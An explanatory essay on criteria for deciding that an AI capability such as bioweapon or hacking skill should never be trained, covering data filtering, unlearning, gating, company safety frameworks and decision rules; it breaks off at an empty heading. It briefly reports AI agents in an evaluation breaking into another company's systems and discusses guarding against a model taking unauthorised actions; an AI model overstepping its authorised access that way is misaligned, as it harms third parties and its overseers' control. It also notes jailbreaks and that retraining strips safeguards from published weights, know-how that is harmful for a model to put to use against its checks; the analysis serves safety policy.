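# Criteria for deciding that an AI capability should not be trained at all

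## Background: the ways to keep a capability out of a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, some of which covers things that could kill many people. Developers usually respond by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. A more drastic approach is to prevent the model from acquiring dangerous abilities at all. OpenAI took a step in that direction with the downloadable model it released in August 2025. The company's documentation, quoted in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025), describes filtering the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Whether a developer should do this, and for which abilities, depends a good deal on how a model acquires its abilities.

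### Where a model's abilities come from

A *capability* is a model's ability to perform a type of task, such as translating French or spotting a bug in a program. Training has two main stages. The first, and by far the largest, is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict a vast corpus of text, one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, *post-training*, the developer shapes the model's behaviour, including its refusals, by showing it sample answers, by rewarding outputs that people prefer, or by rewarding answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

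Developers don't choose each capability a model picks up in pretraining. A model trained on virology papers gets better at virology because that helps it predict the papers. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives models their capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" and that post-training then brings them out in a form people can use. The strong version of this view, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and post-training only surfaces it.

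*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure how much of what a task needs is already in a model. It defines C(T_δ | θ) as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ on a task T using the model's *weights* θ, the numbers that training adjusts. If the model already contains what the task needs, the program can be short. In tests of models with 3 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, translation and instruction following, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. A program that small adds very little to what the model already contains. But getting the best performance from a model fresh from pretraining could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. Post-training therefore makes an ability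 much easier to draw out, even where it isn't the source of the ability.

For someone who wants to withhold a capability, the same quantity is worth reading the other way round. On the hazardous task, C(T_δ | θ) should be large, so that an attacker has to bring most of the information along. (It counts only information. The full *recovery cost* of a withheld capability also includes computation and money.)

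The evidence is more mixed for reasoning than for facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that when pretraining leaves a model weak at retrieving and combining facts, further training of the whole model cannot repair this unless it runs about as long as pretraining did. Models with 8 billion weights began to chain two facts together internally only after a trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based kind of post-training, mostly sharpens reasoning that the base model already has, though long runs can extend it. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that whether it adds anything new depends on the base model. In tests on three small models, some could carry out every step of a task separately but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked examples fixed this. If the same holds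 for large models, a developer who removes the worked solutions but leaves the model able to do every step has done little to keep the capability out.

### Knowledge, skill and inclination

Whether a model helps a user make an influenza virus pass more easily between mammals depends on three things. The first is *knowledge*, meaning facts and protocols, such as which mutations matter and which laboratory steps produce them. The second is *skill*, the ability to use facts, for example to work out why an experiment failed or, in another field, to find a flaw in a piece of software. The third is *inclination*, how readily the model answers instead of refusing. *PropensityBench*, a test of inclination, uses the same distinction between what a model can do and what it would do.

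Most chatbots hold knowledge that they refuse to share. A model can also lack knowledge without refusing questions about it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of experiments by that non-profit research group and its partners, gives the example of a model that never refuses a question about bombs but would be little use to a bomber because it lacks the knowledge to build one.

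Removing text from the training data seems to work for knowledge but work badly for inclinations. In two earlier sets of experiments, models trained without toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on everything. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind EleutherAI's account, reports lasting results from removing biology text and suggests a reason for the difference. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, which a developer can find and remove. Rudeness or eagerness to comply needs no precise facts and can arise from almost anything. The paper presents this explanation as speculation, but it fits the results for both toxic text and biology text.

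Skills are harder to filter out of training data than knowledge. A model finds software flaws largely by reading code closely, and the material that teaches this is more or less all the code in the corpus. A model can also keep a skill after the related knowledge is removed. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a biology abstract in the prompt and asked questions about it, the models did nearly as well as one trained on unfiltered data. A model with a search tool could therefore look up what its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search finds the dangerous facts, a person could have run it without the model. That is a fair answer for a single fact, but a weaker one when the model helps by gathering and combining many facts.

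### Drawing the line, and testing with harmless stand-ins

A developer who wants to keep a capability out of a model has to define its boundaries. Researchers call what the model should be bad at the *forget domain*, and what it should stay good at the *retain domain*. For the virus example, the forget domain might be methods for making pathogens more transmissible or more lethal. The retain domain would include vaccine design, ordinary cell biology and everything outside biology. Some knowledge, such as protocols for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, falls on the border between the two because it is *dual-use*, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses.

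Almost none of the published experiments use a forget domain that is truly dangerous. Rathi and Radford tried to make models bad at medicine while keeping them good at biology. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in two languages, and biology from one trained on Wikipedia. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used general virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as forget domains.

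Researchers have good reasons to test on a harmless substitute such as Spanish. Research models are small, and Rathi and Radford say they could not afford to train one large enough to show real dangerous capabilities, with or without filtering. A public dataset of dangerous knowledge would itself be a hazard, whereas a harmless substitute lets researchers publish their data and let others attack their results. With Spanish, experimenters also know exactly which text belongs to the forget domain. But removing Spanish is an easy test, because nobody needs Spanish to write good English, while a vaccine researcher may well need much of the knowledge that a weapon-maker needs.

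The most common test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) counts 3,668 in the public release. The questions cover knowledge that leads to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, but not the dangerous knowledge itself. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks what a weapon-maker would need, but a high score does not show that the model could develop a weapon from start to finish. The test is also somewhat gameable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

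### Who holds the weights

With a *closed* model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can monitor users' requests, block some of them and fix mistakes for everybody at once. With an *open-weight* model, anyone can download the weights, run them in private and train them further. This greatly benefits researchers and poorer institutions, but it also benefits people with bad intentions, who can train the safeguards away unobserved. The developer cannot recall the copies. Based on evidence from 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

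A closed model can also become an open one if someone steals its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. It therefore makes sense to ask how much protection any safeguard would still provide once an attacker has the weights.

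### Four options for one hazard

Suppose a developer is about to train a model that might be able to explain how to enhance a virus. The developer has four options, which act at different points.

A developer can keep the material out of the training data. In *data filtering*, keyword lists and automatic classifiers remove text on the subject before pretraining, and the model trains on the rest. An attacker with the weights then has no hidden knowledge to unlock and must collect the missing text and train the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of such training, but they acknowledge that this is not much computation for anyone equipped to attempt it. They put more weight on the difficulty of getting the text. WMDP, whose questions and documents are harmless, cost over $200,000 to build, and a collection of hazardous text should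 be harder to assemble.

A developer can train a model so that what it learns about one domain is confined to a *removable module*, a separate set of parameters. In the design of Roland and colleagues, each layer of the network has a core block and several small extra ones. The layer's output is the sum of m_i E_i(h), where h is the input, E_i is block number i, and m_i is a switch set to 1 or 0. The core is always on. The developer can set the virology switch to 1 for a vetted laboratory and to 0 for everyone else. If the developer deletes the virology block before releasing the weights, an attacker who takes them gets roughly what they would get from a filtered model. If the block is still there with its switch at 0, the attacker can set it to 1, and Roland and colleagues found that this restores the capability up to the level of an ordinary model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*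 (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into extra blocks after pretraining and removing those blocks from the public version.

*Unlearning* takes place after the model has learned the material. The developer trains it further to disrupt its internal processing of hazardous text while preserving its processing of harmless text. An attacker with the weights can usually undo this by training on a fairly small amount of relevant text. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, it took 13 million tokens of training to undo one well-known unlearning method, compared with 85 to 92 million to teach filtered models the material.

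A developer can also leave the capability in the model and limit who can use it, which is called *gating*. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests during post-training, and at deployment they add identity checks and classifiers that screen requests and answers. Gating gives some protection against an attacker who can only send requests, though people keep finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. It gives almost none against an attacker who has the weights, because a little further training removes the refusals, and the classifiers and identity checks remain on the developer's servers.

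### Nobody, or only some people

Only filtering the training data aims to produce a model that never had the capability, and a developer that filters may still build another model that has it. It can train one model on all the data for its own staff and approved virologists, and a second on filtered data for the public. Li and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement with unlearning, in which approved users get the original model and the public gets the unlearned one. Both arrangements are forms of access control. Roland and colleagues explicitly present their modules as an alternative to either serving a dual-use capability to everyone or forgoing its benefits.

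Deciding that a capability should not be trained at all means deciding that no version of a model should learn it, rather than that only some people should have access to it. A plan to publish the weights is a reason only to keep the capability out of the published copy. A developer can do that by filtering the training data for that copy alone or by deleting a module from it, while keeping the full version private. The case for never training the capability must therefore rest on the risk that someone steals the full version or that an approved user misuses it, weighed against the good that approved users would have done with it.

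Leaving a capability out of a model may sacrifice less benefit than it seems to, at least where the capability is mostly knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use facts it is given, so a developer could connect it to a database of dual-use virology for trusted users only. Virologists would keep much of the benefit, and a thief who took only the weights would not get the virology. No comparable database can supply a skill such as finding software flaws, so leaving that skill out withholds it from defenders too.

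## Choosing a decision rule

A developer may know that a capability would benefit approved virologists and that a thief could misuse it, but it still needs a rule for deciding whether to train it. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed six. The first sets a limit on expected harm, the second sets a limit on ability, and the third compares the harm with the benefit. The fourth applies a stricter standard to weights that the developer plans to publish. The fifth restricts hazardous data at its source, and the sixth forbids certain capabilities whatever their benefit.

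### A limit on expected harm

A *risk threshold* is a stated level of expected harm that a developer must not exceed. If a capability would push expected harm above the threshold, and no safeguard would bring it back down, the developer does not train it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take the idea from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues say that such thresholds could govern decisions such as whether to start a large training run.

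To apply the rule, a developer has to choose which harms count, set the acceptable level, and estimate how much harm the capability would add. If the developer estimates that training the model would raise the chance of a successful biological attack by 0.01 percentage points, and that such an attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected harm is 0.0001 × 100,000, or 10 deaths. Whether 10 is tolerable is a value judgement, and so is treating a tiny chance of a catastrophe as equal to ten certain deaths. A regulator who rejects that equivalence can set a stricter limit for more severe outcomes.

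The 0.01 is hard to estimate. Aircraft engineers have failure records for parts and millions of flight-hours to check them against, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and a company that wants to go ahead has a strong incentive to pick the low end. Koessler and colleagues accept both points. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set limits on capabilities, then base the decision on those limits. At least until risk estimates improve, they should inform the decision but not settle it.

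That is considerably weaker than "do not train above this level", but I think the idea is still useful. Without some view of how much harm is tolerable, a company cannot explain why it set its capability limit where it did. Koessler and colleagues add that governments are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the level, since the public bears the risk.

### If a model can do this, then these safeguards must exist

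A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a developer must act. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls such abilities tripwires and builds commitments around them. Under these commitments, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, delaying deployment or development if necessary. One candidate for X is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

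Karnofsky proposes five tests for a good tripwire. There should be a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm. The mitigations should be hard to put in place, because a developer can apply an easy fix straight away. The potential damage should be very large, which he takes to mean a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The capability should be clear enough to test for, and it should be able to emerge fairly soon.

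Karnofsky suggests that developers design a *limit eval*, the hardest evaluation they could run in practice. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A developer would rarely need to run the limit eval, because a model that fails a test that is easier to run, of something the harder task requires, would fail the harder task as well. If the model passes the limit eval, the developer has no practical way left to rule out the dangerous capability and should act as though the model has it.

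This rule requires much less knowledge than a risk threshold does. The developer has to find out what the model can do and whether the safeguards work, but not how many terrorists will try to misuse it. Before training, however, there is no model to test, and by the time an evaluation detects the capability, the model has already learned it. "If the model has capability X" must therefore become "if we forecast that the model will have capability X", which brings back some of the guesswork that the rule was supposed to avoid. The rule can also only delay training, because it allows training once the safeguards exist.

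A more damaging complaint is that a company can promise to stop and then rewrite the promise. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement the required protections before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this unconditional commitment in February 2026. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disputed whether this was a clarification or a reversal, and one called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

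Anthropic's argument is a serious one against pausing a whole model, but it is much weaker against leaving out one capability. A developer that withholds detailed virology can still compete on programming, law, mathematics and nearly everything else its customers pay for. Withholding hacking skills would put it at a far greater competitive disadvantage, because those skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

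### Which existing commitments reach training

Company policies mostly use if-then rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which the evaluation group METR produced before Anthropic rewrote its policy, compares twelve published company policies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared components. Crossing a threshold may stop a training run, or it may only require stronger protections for the finished model.

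OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, one of which is High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI can then continue training if it secures the weights adequately, but it must have safeguards against misuse ready before outsiders get access. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company.

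OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model rated Critical, whether or not it plans a release. In biology, the rating applies to a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering process for a biological threat through connected tools without human intervention. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it is to "halt further development". This is the clearest stop rule in any of the company documents. But the halt depends on safeguards, and OpenAI remarks in the change log that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

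Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, distinguishes the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to use classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, monitoring, and security against theft. Its industry recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that neither product use nor stolen weights will make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. Keeping weapons knowledge out of the model could support such an argument, especially about theft, but Anthropic does not list it among the likely measures.

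Anthropic has committed to delaying development in one scenario. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Outside that scenario a pause is optional, and a note on version 3.1 says explicitly that the company can pause development whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). It used some of this freedom in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026), though a pause on general release does not by itself keep a capability out of a model.

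Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) likewise starts from critical capability levels. Its main checkpoint comes late. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* explains that a corporate governance body must approve a *safety case*, a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, before general release. Security for the weights matters earlier because someone could steal them before then.

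The European Union goes further on paper. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks commit to basing decisions about whether to proceed with *development*, as well as release and use, on whether those risks are acceptable. The Code lists filtering training data as an example of a possible safety measure but does not require it. Companies also define their own criteria for acceptable risk, so how much the development commitment restrains them depends on those criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for the EU and California, applies the company's risk process to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

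None of these documents requires a developer not to train a dangerous capability if the developer can protect the model well enough. OpenAI had to apply its own stop rule in the summer of 2026.

### What OpenAI did when a model reached the Critical level

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had rated at that level in any category. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

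OpenAI was already dealing with a separate accident, in which agents running one of its hacking evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a model can cause harm during development, even when no customer is using it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it secured its research systems. It tightened the isolation of programs written by models and cut off risky workloads from the internet. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish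 within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer. On August 28 it restarted the big reinforcement-learning run it had stopped, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experiments when it published *Path to Astra*. In that paper, OpenAI accepts that it must guard against people using Astra for serious attacks and against Astra taking unauthorised actions itself, both during development and before deployment. It chose to gate access to the hacking capability, with advanced cybersecurity work open at first only to a small group of testers and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It does not commit to removing the capability or keeping it out of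 later models.

The if-then rule stopped real training runs, at real cost, which is some evidence against the charge that such commitments are empty. But it delayed a capability that OpenAI still intended to develop, and the company was writing parts of the rule as it went. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might have reached that level, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still in progress.

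OpenAI has since argued for making the decision earlier, well before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This could still be too late for dangerous knowledge, since a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining.

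### Comparing the harm with the lost use

Under a cost-benefit rule, a developer withholds a capability only if the harm this prevents outweighs the benefits it gives up. Karnofsky endorses a version of this in principle: the expected damages a mitigation prevents should outweigh its downsides, including delays or restrictions on beneficial uses. Anthropic commits to a looser version in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, where it must explain whether, and why, the benefits of its models justify the risks. Since these reports mostly cover models already in use, they serve more to review past decisions than to decide what to train.

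The developer has to estimate the benefits as well as everything that a risk threshold requires. It also has to compare withholding the capability with alternatives such as gating. If gating would prevent 90% of the misuse, withholding would prevent only the remaining 10% and give up all the good that approved users would have done. Comparing withholding only with releasing the capability without safeguards would make withholding look much better than it is.

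*Marginal risk* is the risk that one model adds to what already exists. If a rival already offers the same help to anyone who asks, leaving it out of your own model prevents little harm. Marginal risk is sensible to measure, but relying on it is dangerous because five companies could each point to the other four, conclude that their own contribution is negligible, and train the capability.

The companies know about this trap. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but it must judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. These rules are useful, but they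 do not prevent a gradual decline in safety in which each company stays slightly safer than the worst one.

Many people object that cost-benefit reasoning is unfair here, because the company and its customers get most of the benefit, while the victims of a pandemic could be anyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. Adding up the costs and benefits doesn't show who bears the harm. Defenders can answer that every other rule makes the same trade implicitly. A limit of 10 expected deaths a year also implies a judgment about how much benefit justifies 10 deaths, and Koessler and colleagues list the weighing of harms against benefits among the choices that anyone setting a risk threshold must make. I find this a convincing argument for doing the calculation, but a much weaker one for letting the company that profits do it alone.

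### A stricter standard when nobody can take it back

The irreversibility rule is stricter for the published copy because nobody can recall published weights. The developer leaves the capability out of that copy unless there is good evidence that it is safe even after retraining.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision cannot be undone and better information is coming, keeping the option open has value even for someone who is not averse to risk. Suppose, for example, that a model yields 10 units of benefit a year if its weights are published and 8 if it stays on the developer's servers. Under either arrangement, there is a one-in-ten chance that people will misuse it badly, causing 60 units of harm a year, and the first year will reveal whether they do.

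Over one year, publishing looks better, with an expected value of 10 − 6 = 4 against 8 − 6 = 2 for hosting. Over two years, the published model is worth 20 − 12 = 8. The hosted model is worth 2 in the first year and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 in the second, because the developer withdraws the capability if the misuse has appeared. Its total is 9.2, so being able to withdraw the capability is enough to reverse the ranking.

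Besides the ordinary forecast, a developer needs to know whether it would learn anything useful by waiting and how much retraining would restore the capability. No major company framework sets a separate numerical limit for published weights. OpenAI's framework comes closest. Under it, releasing an existing model's weights can trigger a new assessment, and when a release is planned, testers should retrain the model as an attacker would. OpenAI also filtered biosecurity text out of the training data for its 2025 downloadable model, which fits the same logic.

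Supporters of open models reply that the bar protects very little if someone else publishes an equivalent model a few months later. This is often true for a single developer, but a delay still has some value if vaccine makers and software defenders use the time. Meanwhile, the developer can reserve the full model for approved users.

### Restricting the data at its source

All the rules so far leave the decision with whoever builds the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes acting earlier, by controlling the data from which a model could learn. It sorts types of pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, a name that echoes laboratory biosafety levels, according to how much each type would be expected to contribute to dangerous capabilities if someone trained a model on it. It also proposes a system for governing newly created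 dual-use pathogen data.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose data controls aimed mainly at AI models for biology, which learn from sequences, structures, images and measurements of what biological molecules do. They argue that computing power and programming skill are now so widely available that data may be one of the best remaining points of control. More than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls against harmful uses of AI at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

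Whoever runs the tiers has to know which kinds of data produce which capabilities. Experimenters can make progress on this scientific question by training models with and without a given dataset, and they don't need to guess how many people will attempt an attack. A data rule would also apply to every developer, including small ones with no safety framework, so no company would fall behind its competitors by being careful.

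Tiered data restrictions do little about material that is already published. A new tier cannot recall a dataset that thousands of laboratories have downloaded, and chatbots learn much of their virology from papers and textbooks that governments are unlikely to restrict. Even for new data, restrictions could slow research on vaccines and outbreak surveillance, particularly at institutions without the money or connections to get approved. The response to these objections is to keep the top tiers narrow and focus on data that does not exist yet. Measuring how new mutations change a virus requires expensive laboratory work, and funders can attach conditions before it begins.

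Under the tiers, an approved laboratory could still train a dangerous capability, but it would be much harder to train one by accident or without permission.

### Forbidding a capability outright, and how past bans fared

Under a categorical prohibition, or *red line*, a developer does not train certain capabilities however large the benefit. Its most prominent supporters are scientists and former officials. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western AI researchers proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026.

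A red line takes the least information to apply, because the developer only has to determine whether the capability falls inside the forbidden class. That is hard to determine for general models. A model that explains vaccine development well will also explain something about how viruses spread, and at some point this becomes a "substantial" increase in a weapon-maker's ability. Defining the class broadly forbids useful medicine, but developers can evade a narrow definition.

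People who favour red lines can answer that bluntness is their appeal. Every other rule leaves a company with a launch date room to argue. A prohibition is harder to bargain down, and outsiders can more easily see when someone has broken it. History offers some evidence on whether such bans work in practice, but the record is mixed.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, security guarantees, inspections and controls on uranium and plutonium all helped limit the number. Secrecy about weapon design was less effective. In the 1960s a US weapons laboratory asked a few newly qualified physicists to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. OpenAI says it gives nuclear risks a lower category in its framework because basic design information is public, while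 fissile material and specialised equipment remain hard to get. The world has limited the spread of the bomb largely by guarding materials, but a model's weights differ from plutonium because anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing.

Encryption is the closer parallel, and its history is a worrying precedent for any attempt to forbid AI skill at finding software flaws. For decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The encryption program PGP still spread around the world over the internet in 1991, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Meanwhile, companies had built deliberately weak encryption for foreign customers. Ordinary software continued to support it, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit that support to break connections to modern websites. The controls had failed to contain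 the knowledge and left defenders less secure.

Biology has a more encouraging precedent. In 1974 leading scientists asked colleagues to hold off on certain genetic engineering experiments, and researchers largely complied until safety rules from the Asilomar meeting replaced the pause. Pauses since then have come too late or covered too little. Influenza researchers stopped work on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals in January 2012, after two teams had succeeded, and journals published both results that year. The US paused funding for similar research from 2014 to 2017, then moved to case-by-case review. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons entirely since 1975, but it has no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in breach of it.

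In the most relevant and most recent case, 38 scientists writing in *Science* in December 2024 called for nobody to create mirror bacteria. These would be living cells built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them, so an escaped strain could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells. The group asked funders not to support that goal unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe, but exempted work on individual mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs.

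It is too early to say that the call has succeeded, because the technology was probably at least a decade away. But mirror bacteria were a good target. Nobody had built one, few laboratories could try, no industry depended on them, and biologists can say fairly exactly what would count as one. Very few AI capabilities meet all those conditions. Training a model specifically on methods for enhancing pandemic viruses comes fairly close. General skill in virology does not, and skill in hacking fails almost every condition. I therefore think a red line makes sense for a few narrow biological capabilities and almost nothing else.

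### One case under all six rules

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, forecasters expect a general model to help a trained biologist make an influenza virus more transmissible. The developer can host the model on its own servers, with safeguards that have passed their tests, or publish the weights. If the developer hosts the model, the capability would cause 40 expected deaths a year and save 60 lives through faster vaccine research. If it publishes the weights, retraining would remove the safeguards, and the capability would cause 400 expected deaths a year and save 150 lives. The developer's risk threshold is 25 expected deaths a year.

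If the weights are published, five of the rules point towards leaving the capability out, and the result of the data rule depends on which data the developer used. If the model stays on the servers, the rules give different results. The risk threshold and the cost-benefit rule use the same estimate of 40 deaths but give opposite results, because only the cost-benefit rule includes the 60 lives saved.

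| Rule | Hosted on the developer's servers | Published weights | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Do not train: 40 is above 25 | Do not train: 400 is above 25 | Safeguards that bring expected deaths to 25 or fewer |
| If-then capability threshold | Train: the named safeguards exist and passed their tests | Leave it out until safeguards can survive retraining | A failed safeguard test, or a durable new safeguard |
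| Cost-benefit | Train: 60 lives saved against 40 lost | Leave it out: 150 saved against 400 lost | New estimates of harm or benefit, or a better alternative such as a removable module |
| Irreversibility | No extra restriction, unless theft of the weights is likely | Leave it out of the published copy | Strong evidence that the capability is safe even in retrained copies |
| Data tiers | Train on restricted data only with approval; public papers remain available | The same, with approval probably harder to get | Moving the relevant data to another tier |
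| Categorical prohibition | Do not train | Do not train | Redrawing the line itself |

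## Forecasting the hazard before training

Most of these rules depend on what a model will be able to do, which a developer has to forecast in three steps. It first estimates how good the model will be in general from the model's planned size and the amount of training data. It then uses that to estimate how good the model will be at the hazardous task, and finally how much harm people would do with that ability. The errors multiply, so if the second estimate is too low by a factor of 3 and the third by a factor of 10, the developer will expect 10 deaths where it should expect 300.

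### General performance

Researchers usually measure a model's general performance by its *loss*, also called log-perplexity. They test the model on text that was not in its training data and average −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training run. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one in 2022:

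L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, and is planning one with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens. The new run needs about 10,000 times as much computation. The formula gives the small model a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58 and the large one 1.69 + 0.07 + 0.15 = 1.91. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token should therefore rise from about 8% to about 15%.

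A developer trains a series of small models, fits its own constants to the results and extends the curve to larger models. This works very well as long as the training recipe stays the same. OpenAI closely predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

But developers keep improving their training recipes. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the old line for another nine months would have predicted a drop of 0.017. The drop on the new line was 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the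 old rate.

Some of the bend could be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its text sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the small sample explains the change.

OpenAI's own researchers were presumably less surprised, since they could try the new recipe on small models first. Outsiders can't do that, and they often don't know the size of the run either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, far below what outsiders had assumed. A regulator who wants a forecast should ask for the developer's small-model runs, because public estimates are a poor substitute.

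### The hazardous task

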